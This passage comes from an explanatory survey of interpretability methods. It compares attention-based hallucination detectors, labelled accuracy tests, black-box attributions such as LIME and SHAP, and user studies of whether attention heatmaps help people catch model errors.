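The methods described so far try to explain an output whether or not it is correct. Some researchers also hope to use attention to identify wrong answers without having the right ones for comparison. They call an answer a hallucination if it is fluent but false, or if the text it was supposed to rely on doesn't support it. They look for attention patterns that are more common in such answers.

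### From attention maps to a risk score

Nearly all of these detectors work in the same way:

1. The model answers a question while the software records the attention weights of every head.
2. A formula reduces each head's weights to one or a few numbers. In a model with 1,024 heads, a text of 500 tokens has about 128 million weights, far too many to use directly.
3. A classifier, usually logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1.
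4. The software flags answers whose risk is above some threshold.

Researchers usually evaluate the risk scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers have risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers have risks of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher risk in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

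AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning depends on both. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.86 might flag 80% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 225 right ones, so about three quarters of its warnings are false alarms.

### Attention to the supplied text

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model inventing details attends less to the text it is supposed to summarise or answer from. For each head and each new token, they calculated

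lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the average weight on a token of the supplied text and N is the average weight on a token the model has already generated. Because these are averages, the ratio differs from the share of attention on the supplied text. If 100 supplied tokens receive 0.8 of the weight and 10 generated tokens receive 0.2, C is 0.008 and N is 0.02. The ratio is then only 0.29, although most of the weight is on the supplied text.

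Their detector averages each head's ratios over a stretch of the answer and applies logistic regression to the averages from Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads. They tested it on news summaries and on questions with accompanying documents, and compared it with a classifier that uses the model's internal vectors. These are the AUROCs for detectors trained on the questions.

| Detector | Marked passages, questions | Marked passages, summaries | 8-token windows, questions | 8-token windows, summaries |
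|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Internal vectors, layer 28 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |

The first two columns of results overstate how well Lookback Lens would work in practice, because an annotator had already separated the false passages from the true ones, which nobody can do for a new answer without checking it. The windows are a more realistic test. On them, Lookback Lens did well on questions but only moderately on summaries, a task it had not seen in training. It still did better than a large entailment model, which predicts from the text alone whether a document supports a statement and scored 0.571 on the same windows.

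### Spectral measures and attention sinks

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treated each attention map as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are attention weights. Their method, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to find bottlenecks in networks. A decoder's tokens can't attend to later ones, which makes the matrix triangular and reduces the calculation to a subtraction:

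eigenvalue for a token = average weight it receives from itself and later tokens − weight it gives itself

A token that receives an average attention weight of 0.30 and attends to itself with a weight of 0.10 has an eigenvalue of 0.20. LapEigvals takes the highest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was between 0.791 and 0.889 on six question-answering datasets.

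In SinkProbe, a 2026 method, Binkowski and colleagues left out the subtraction and used the highest averages directly, which measure how strongly tokens act as attention sinks. They argue that LapEigvals already relied on sink strength, but the subtraction changes the score of the most common sink, the first token. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, so its eigenvalue in LapEigvals can't be above 0 however much attention it receives, whereas in SinkProbe it usually has the highest score.

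SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset when compared with six other attention-based methods. The comparison used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, which covered factual questions and mathematics. The table gives some of the results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the other three datasets in the table test factual knowledge.

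| Method | GSM8K | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore (no training) | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.659 | 0.678 |
| The same measure, trained | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| LapEigvals | 0.804 | 0.765 | 0.860 | 0.806 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.866 | 0.804 |
| SinkProbe | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.878 | 0.821 |

SinkProbe's lead is small. On NQ-Open it scored 0.005 higher than lookback ratios, while each method's score varied by more than 0.02 between test splits. Training made a much larger difference, raising AttentionScore's AUROC by 0.08 to 0.15. The untrained version averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself over all heads, whereas the trained version scores each head separately and learns from labelled answers how to combine the scores. In the 2025 study, the untrained version did even worse, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.59 on Llama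 3.1 8B, so its performance also seems sensitive to the set-up.

Some spectral methods are said to need no training. According to *Geometry of Reason* (2026), valid mathematical reasoning leaves a spectral signature in attention across model architectures, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁷. One of its measures is the Fiedler value, which *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) defines as the second smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. A low value means that the attention graph is close to splitting into separate pieces. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that valid and invalid reasoning differ on average, but the two groups can still overlap a great deal. The best measure was the Fiedler value for ordinary language but a different one for formal proofs, so someone with a new kind of text would need examples of valid and invalid reasoning to know which measure to use.

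### Concentrated and dispersed attention

Another signal is how concentrated a head's attention is. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, compared each row of weights with a uniform row, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = ln T − H

Here T is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. For our weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, H is 0.833 and ln 3 is 1.099, so the divergence is 0.27. It would be 0 for equal weights and 1.10 if one token received all the weight.

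The detector averages each head's divergence over the answer and applies logistic regression, with a penalty that removes most heads. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA result rests on only 216 multiple-choice questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the detector scored 0.78 with Mistral 7B. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree, scored 0.70 in the same comparison. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so the answers tested may not have been the same.

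The divergence can reach higher values in longer texts, because ln T grows, so a detector might partly be measuring length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes a similar objection to Laplacian features, although LapEigvals divides by the number of later tokens to reduce the problem. On TriviaQA, Van Dijk found that neither prompt length nor answer length separated right from wrong answers well. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the detection result there, but the check covered only one model and one dataset.

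In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) studied whether unstable attention accompanies errors in mathematics. For each generated token, they averaged the attention entropy of the heads in each layer and calculated the standard deviation across layers. They then averaged these standard deviations over the answer. They call the measure temporal, but it describes variation between layers. If the entropy in every layer jumped from 1 to 3 between one token and the next, the standard deviation would be 0 at both tokens.

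They compared a classifier using several attention measures, including this one, with a classifier using the model's output probabilities.

| Dataset | Model | AUROC from output probabilities | AUROC from attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The largest gain occurred where the output probabilities were least informative, and it was measured on only 254 problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion between layers, because the attention classifier used the average and maximum entropy as well, and both had considerable weight in its predictions. These results suggest attention adds some information about errors, but an AUROC of 0.66 is too low to rely on for individual answers.

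### Information flow in failed retrieval answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. The model can still answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues traced how information moved through Llama 3 8B in such cases. They built a graph for each answer, with links showing how much the vectors at one token contributed to those at another and eventually to the answer's logit. The calculation includes the value vectors and an approximation of the MLPs, so the method is closer to the attribution methods described earlier than to a summary of attention weights.

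Guo and colleagues compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three datasets. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few central tokens. In a further test of 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages, less information flowed among the question's tokens in early layers when the answer was wrong, and more went directly from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this as matching the question's surface wording without processing its meaning.

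A neural network trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate at detecting wrong answers than Llama was when asked whether its answer was correct. The comparison favours the graphs because the network learned from 500 labelled answers per dataset, while Llama had no such training.

### Where the labels enter

None of these detectors needs the correct answer to the question it is checking, but most were trained on other answers that a person or another model had already judged right or wrong.

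| Detector | Source of the labels | Where the labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | A language model as judge | Evaluation only |
| Lookback Lens | GPT-4o | Training and evaluation |
| LapEigvals | GPT-4o mini | Training and evaluation |
| SinkProbe | A language model comparing with reference answers | Training and evaluation |
| Attention divergence | Automatic match with reference answers | Training and evaluation |
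| Attention dispersion | Automatic match with reference answers | Training and evaluation |
| Retrieval graphs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Training and evaluation |

More and Pawar's detector as a whole is supervised, because the AUROCs they report come from a logistic regression trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. They call their metric unsupervised, which is true only of the formula for dispersion.

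When a language model supplies the labels, the detector learns to predict that model's labels, including the wrong ones. Chuang and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's labels on 70 summaries and found 97% agreement. This is reassuring for summaries, but the sample is small and covers only one task.

Choosing a threshold can also require labels. AUROC avoids this by comparing scores without a threshold. Guo and colleagues flag an answer when its estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5, so their threshold depends on the training labels but needs no new ones. A developer who wants to keep false alarms below a limit such as 5% has to measure them on labelled answers from the intended use. Without labels, the developer could still send the riskiest 5% of answers to a human reviewer, but wouldn't know how many errors remained among the rest.

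### From detecting an error to explaining it

Even a perfect detector might not identify the cause of an error. If a question is about an obscure person, the model's lack of knowledge could produce both a wrong answer and unusual attention. The attention would then predict the error without causing it, and correcting the attention wouldn't supply the missing fact.

There is some evidence for a common cause of this kind. In one experiment with TriviaQA, van Dijk measured attention divergence on the prompt alone and got an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 on the answer's tokens. Much of the signal therefore existed before the model began its answer, and may reflect how difficult the question was for the model. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, also predict errors before generation, by training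 a classifier on how often ten sampled answers were wrong. The "attention" in their title refers to the classifier, which learns how much weight to give the model's internal vector at each token, so their results aren't evidence about the model's own attention weights.

The learned coefficients in Lookback Lens also differ in sign, so more attention to the supplied text made an answer look more reliable in some heads and less reliable in others. The detector needed both kinds of head to do well. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind keep the answer consistent with itself. If so, insufficient attention to the document is too simple an explanation even for the errors this detector catches.

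When van Dijk deleted the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's input, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so other heads evidently carry similar information about errors. But the model itself still ran with all its heads, so the experiment can't show which heads caused the errors. Van Dijk acknowledges this limit, writing that the classifier "should not be viewed as an explanation".

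SinkProbe provides some evidence about the mechanism. When Binkowski and colleagues trained its classifier to use as few numbers as possible, it kept only 1% to 4% of them. They then measured the heads' output vectors at the tokens that most influenced the classifier. With Llama 3.2 3B, the lengths of these vectors tended to differ most between wrong and right answers in the middle layers, where the classifier's coefficients were also large. They conclude that the classifier tends to rely on sinks with large value vectors, even though its only input is attention weights.

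This makes it more likely that the signal comes from a part of the computation that affects the answer, since sinks with short value vectors contribute little. But the evidence is indirect, because the length of a head's output depends on the attention weights as well as the value vectors, and the pattern did not hold in every layer. The study also didn't test whether changing the sinks removes the errors. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational and propose such a test as future work.

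Guo and colleagues did intervene, on the 667 questions with mixed passages. In early layers, they multiplied the attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved the attention to retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the generated answer by the same factor of 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

This is better causal evidence than any AUROC because changing the attention changed the answers. But it doesn't show which of the three changes helped, and Guo and colleagues didn't compare them with an arbitrary reweighting of similar size. They also appear to have used the same questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so to learn whether attention was responsible for a particular wrong answer, we would still have to rerun the model with altered attention.

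Lookback Lens also improved outputs, but without changing the model's attention. At each step the model generated eight continuations, and the detector chose the one with the lowest estimated risk. The share of accurate summaries on a second news dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing among continuations this way can help even if the detector's signal only accompanies errors and doesn't cause them.

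### New tasks and new models

A detector trained on labelled answers is most useful if it also works on data without labels. Lookback Lens fell to 0.661 on an unfamiliar task, which suggests that this is difficult. LapEigvals also lost accuracy on datasets it was not trained on. It transferred especially badly to and from TruthfulQA, although Binkowski and colleagues note that this dataset is small and unbalanced. In van Dijk's study, no attention head was useful on all four datasets.

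Moving a detector to a different model is even harder, because head 13 in layer 30 of one model has no particular relation to head 13 in layer 30 of another. Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from Llama 2 7B to the closely related 13B model. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. With marked passages, the transferred detector's AUROC on a new task was 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for questions, compared with about 0.84 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself.

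In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar models. They first compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). They then trained detectors on answers from five models, with labels showing which tokens were hallucinated, and tested them on a sixth, leaving out each of the six models in turn. AUROC here compares individual tokens, not whole answers.

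| Detector | Average AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| The model's output probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback ratios were close to chance and did worse than the probabilities the model gave to its own words. LEMON did better because it treats the heads in a layer as interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which head does which job. It also uses the output probabilities, and without them its average fell to 0.656. On ten further models answering general-knowledge questions, LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for the probabilities alone, though the probabilities did better on one model, Phi-4-mini. LEMON needs no labelled answers from a new model, but even at its best average, it gives a token outside any hallucination a higher risk score than a hallucinated one in about three of every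 ten comparisons.

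## Comparison with testing outputs against expected answers

LEMON and similar detectors learn from labelled answers, but developers usually use such answers for a simpler test, counting how many of a model's outputs are right. The count describes the model's performance on a kind of input, whereas an attention explanation concerns a single output.

### What a score of 90% establishes

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the questions a company's customers ask, the score estimates the model's accuracy on that population. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

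1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The accuracy on the population is therefore probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With only 100 questions, the margin would be 5.9 points. Even a model that gets all 1,000 questions right could have an error rate of about 0.3% on the population.

Suppose a second model gets 880 of the same questions right. The two models' intervals overlap, but a better comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the first model alone was right on 25 questions and the second alone on 5, the difference is 20 questions, with a margin of about 11. If the counts were 60 and 40, the difference would still be 20, but the margin would be almost 20, so the difference could more easily be due to chance.

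These calculations use only the number of right answers, so they can't show why the model got any particular one right. The margin of error would be the same whether the model got its 900 right answers by reasoning, by recall or by guessing from a few words.

The average is also a poor guide to how likely a particular answer is to be right. Suppose 800 of the questions are routine and the model gets 784 (98%) right, while the other 200 concern obscure people and it gets 116 (58%) right. Someone who asks about an obscure person should expect an error 42% of the time, not 10%. Testers can divide the questions into narrower groups, but each group then has fewer questions and a wider margin of error, which is already nearly 7 points for the group of 200. Testing a single question shows only whether that answer was right and doesn't explain why the model gave it.

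Explaining individual predictions matters when a decision affects a particular person. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) cite the "right to explanation" in European data protection law, which they interpret as requiring an AI system to justify specific decisions. Under that reading, a bank can't comply by telling a rejected applicant that its model is right 90% of the time.

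### When a score is misleading

A model can get the right answer by using a shortcut, a pattern that works on the test but fails elsewhere. A well-known demonstration in language is HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. They suspected that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another often just checked for shared words. HANS therefore includes pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the second doesn't follow. BERT scored about 84% on the standard test but usually did far worse than guessing on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

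HANS is also a labelled test, so finding a shortcut doesn't always require looking inside the model. But its designers had to guess the shortcut before they could write sentences to expose it.

A more recent example uses mathematics problems that researchers altered by adding a condition. One problem asks for the largest value of ab²c³d⁴ when four positive numbers a, b, c and d add up to 10. The altered version adds that a is 10 and the others are 0, which makes the value 0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the addition and gave roughly the answer to the original problem. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on altered problems from the MATH-500 collection in *HoT*. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models solved only 24% to 44% of them. Newer models may do better. A right answer to the original problem would not have shown whether the model read the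 conditions or followed a familiar solution.

The altered problem is faulty because it calls the numbers positive and then sets three of them to zero, so someone could reasonably object to the expected answer. Widely used tests have similar errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that uses automated tests to check a model's code. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the remaining problems, because OpenAI had selected the ones that were hardest for models.

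The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which makes scores too high. Suppose 200 of our 1,000 questions were in a model's training data with their answers, and the model gets all 200 right. It can then reach 900 by answering only 700 of the other 800 correctly, so its accuracy on new questions is 87.5%, not 90%. The margin of error doesn't cover this, because the formula assumes that the test questions are like those the model will be given later. Faulty answers make the problem worse, because on those questions a model that has memorised the wrong expected answer scores higher than one that works out the right answer.

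### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Unlike a test against expected answers, a faithful explanation doesn't show whether the output is true. If an MLP had stored France as the country for "Rome", interventions could have explained the output "France" just as faithfully.

An explanation of one output doesn't provide an error rate, and it may not extend to similar inputs. Luger and colleagues had to try one year after another to learn that their explanation for 1776 doesn't hold for 1990.

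Explanations can still suggest where errors are likely. Wang and colleagues tried sentences that repeat "Alice" because of the circuit they found in GPT-2 small, but they could measure the higher error rate only because they knew the correct name in each sentence.

### Explaining an output without looking inside

It is fairer to compare attention with black-box methods, such as leave-one-out, that also explain a single output without needing a correct answer. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends leave-one-out by removing random combinations of words. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original text, and uses each word's coefficient as that word's attribution.

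SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates each word's Shapley value, with the probability of the output as the payoff. Removing only the two names from "Rome, the Eternal City, is in" shows how this helps, with the same invented probabilities for "Italy" as before.

| Names in the text | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 |
| Only "Rome" | 0.74 |
| Only "the Eternal City" | 0.76 |
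| Neither | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives "Rome" a score of 0.04 and "the Eternal City" a score of 0.06, so neither seems to matter. The Shapley value of "Rome" is 0.34, the average of 0.04 and the 0.64 that "Rome" adds when the other name is absent. The same calculation gives "the Eternal City" 0.36, and the two values add up to 0.70, the full effect of both names. LIME gives the same values here if it weights all four versions equally. If it gives very little weight to the version with neither name, its values are close to those from leave-one-out, so the result depends on a setting the user chooses.

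Sun describes explanations that score pairs of tokens instead of single ones. In our example, the interaction between the names is 0.80 − 0.74 − 0.76 + 0.10 = −0.60, so each name adds much less when the other is present. The Shapley values of 0.34 and 0.36 don't show this redundancy and might suggest that the names contribute separately. The interaction lets us identify redundant clues without access to the model's internals.

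Exact Shapley values for 20 words would require over a million runs, so SHAP estimates them from a sample of word combinations. Both methods also need the probability of the output. If a model's interface returns only text, users can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 answers and a true probability of 0.80, however, the margin of error is about 0.08, which is too wide to detect a change of 0.04.

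#### Paired inputs

Like leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP produce strange texts. Paired inputs avoid this problem by comparing two ordinary inputs that differ in one respect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' descriptions differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age affected the result. Models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so it is safer to repeat both prompts before drawing this conclusion.

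A pair of inputs can also refute a reason the model gives. In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, which that principle can't explain.

#### The model's own reasons

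Mayne and colleagues measured more generally how well a model's explanation predicts its behaviour. They took cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and paired each with another case that differed in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other. The predictor guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is

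normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, they achieve 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, this share was between 11.0% and 36.5%. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, because the predictor only has to guess what the model will say. Mayne and colleagues did use correct answers, where the datasets had them, to select a balanced set of cases.

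The explanations were therefore informative on average, but this doesn't establish that they described how the model reached its answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell from 35.0% to 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. However, explanations from a model with no access to the first one's computation still provided most of the gain.

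For the ten models with separate figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Since the predictors were language models, the results don't show how much the explanations would help people.

### What access to the inside adds

Black-box methods are enough for many questions about a single output. Someone who wants to know whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis can change the age and run the model again. Attention weights would be weaker evidence, because a head can attend to the age without changing the answer.

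Raw attention weights did worse than LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but it had to run the classifier many more times.

Explaining how a model got from the input to the output requires access to its internals. Changing the colour in the banana prompt shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depends on the colour, but comparing outputs could not have revealed the concordance and discordance heads. Similarly, deleting names from a sentence can't reveal the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

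Studying attention also allows experiments that no change to the text could reproduce. Kamath and colleagues edited only the keys at "Sally" to separate the reason for attending to that word from the information copied from it. Removing "Sally" from the text would have changed both.

The advantage therefore comes mainly from intervening on internal components and analysing features, and much less from heatmaps of attention weights. Heatmaps might still be worthwhile if they helped people judge a model better, and researchers have tested directly whether they do.

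### Whether highlights help people judge a model

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about images. The model predates transformers in this field but uses attention on both the image and the question. Each worker saw 50 images for practice and 50 for the test, all with the same question. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer.

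Attention maps made no statistically significant difference to either task. Seeing what the model did during practice raised the workers' accuracy at predicting success or failure from 62.66% to about 75.8%, and at predicting the exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. The second improvement required no labels, because the workers saw only the model's outputs. They learned, for instance, that the model nearly always answered "no" when asked if it was raining. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

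In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues repeated the first task with a transformer. They made a map by averaging the attention over all heads in the last layer. Separate groups of people, with and without this map, judged whether the model would be right. Two more groups saw a different attention map together with an "error map" of image regions likely to cause mistakes. The table shows how often each group judged correctly.

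| What people saw | When the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 64.02% | 49.31% | 57.18% |
| Average attention map | 63.16% | 49.56% | 56.87% |
| Map from one selected head, with error map | 59.53% | 60.42% | 60.00% |
| Map trained to match human attention, with error map | 65.21% | 55.06% | 60.13% |

The average attention map didn't help. People tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the model attended to relevant parts almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The average correlation between its attention and where people looked was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one case, the map highlighted the truck, but the model still gave the wrong type of truck.

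Error maps raised overall accuracy by about 3 points. But with the map from one selected head, people became better at recognising wrong answers and worse at recognising right ones, so part of the change may be due to increased suspicion. The error maps also came from an extra network that was trained on labelled answers. Ray and colleagues report that this network could itself predict with about 70% accuracy whether the model was right, so showing people its prediction might have helped them more than showing them its map.

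#### Noticing a shortcut

Highlights might also reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

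One group of participants saw heatmaps based on gradients, and another saw the training images that most influenced the output. A third group saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines. The control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the models that relied on shortcuts.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
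|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but only those who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible shortcuts tended to reject the model. In a separate analysis, heatmaps often highlighted the tag even for models that didn't rely on it, so highlighting a shortcut doesn't prove that the model uses it. None of these heatmaps showed attention weights, but attention maps have the same weakness.

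These results suggest that explanations, like tests such as HANS, work best when somebody already suspects a particular shortcut. An explanation can still help somebody form that suspicion, but people may not recognise an unfamiliar pattern in it.

People interviewed about text classifiers for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) had a similar difficulty. They saw which words had led a model to classify a review as deceptive. When they couldn't make sense of them, they ignored the words or made up explanations that had no basis in the model's behaviour. Adding a language model's description of a broader pattern helped eight participants reason about more than individual words. However, these descriptions were conjectures, so they could also have been plausible but wrong.

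#### Rejecting wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues prompted language models to highlight the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them. These highlights are part of the model's output and have no direct connection to its attention weights. The researchers then had 63 students check answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw only answers with highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

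| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more often than wrong. Their figures imply that this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor measure if the purpose of checking is to catch mistakes. Suppose students like these checked 1,000 answers, of which 900 were right. Without highlights, they would catch about 72 of the 100 wrong answers and wrongly reject about 191 right ones. With highlights, they would catch only about 55 wrong answers and wrongly reject about 140 right ones. Individual students' results varied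 widely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance but often had no effect or harmed it, and the result depended heavily on what the researchers compared them with. The evidence is weaker for current language models because most of these studies used images and few tested attention weights directly. Still, developers should not assume that showing users an attention heatmap will help them recognise wrong answers.

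### Access and cost

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a labelled test or compare paired inputs, but reading its attention requires access to the model's parameters or to software that exposes the attention weights. The interfaces to leading commercial models return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention, so outside researchers can analyse attention only in models whose developers have released the parameters. Kamath and colleagues could study Haiku because they worked at the company that made it.

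Storage can also be a problem for long texts. With 100,000 tokens, one head's full table contains 10 billion weights. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such tables, which take up about 20 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Omitting the zeros for later tokens halves this. To see what the last position attended to, only one row from each head is needed, or about 205 megabytes in total. Rollout and other methods that trace information through several layers also need the rows for earlier positions. Fast implementations of attention calculate the weights in small blocks and discard them, so the weights usually have to be calculated again before anyone can read them.

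Black-box explanations of long texts also take a lot of compute. Leave-one-out needs 100,000 additional runs to test every token of a 100,000-token text. Removing one 200-token passage at a time reduces this to 500 runs but gives a coarser explanation. For a labelled test, most of the work may be writing the expected answers. If an expert needs ten minutes for each, 1,000 answers take about 167 hours. Developers can reuse these answers for many models, at least until the questions appear in training data, but they have to produce a new explanation for each output.

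Some recent models also have fewer attention weights to examine. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses softmax attention in only one of every four layers. The other layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which they update with each new token. These layers produce no softmax weights, so a map of the remaining attention layers leaves out much of the movement of information between tokens. Labelled tests and black-box explanations work on such models without changes.

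Access and cost limit the choice of method, but the choice depends first on the question.

| Question | Suitable method | Correct answers needed? | Internal access needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong on inputs of this kind? | Labelled test on a random sample | Yes | No |
| Is this answer true? | Comparison with a reliable source | Yes, for this question | No |
| Which of many answers should someone check first? | Trained attention-based detector | Yes, for training | Yes |
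| Which words affected this output? | Leave-one-out, LIME or SHAP | No | No |
| Did one fact, such as a patient's age, affect this output? | Paired inputs | No | No |
| Does the model rely on a suspected shortcut? | Test like HANS, or many paired inputs | For a test like HANS | No |
| How much did a head copy from each position? | Attention weights together with value vectors | No | Yes |
| Why did a head attend to a position? | QK attribution, followed by changes to the features | No | Yes |
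| Did this output depend on a particular head? | Ablation or activation patching | No | Yes |
| Does an explanation help people to catch errors? | User study that includes wrong answers | Yes | Only if the explanation uses it |
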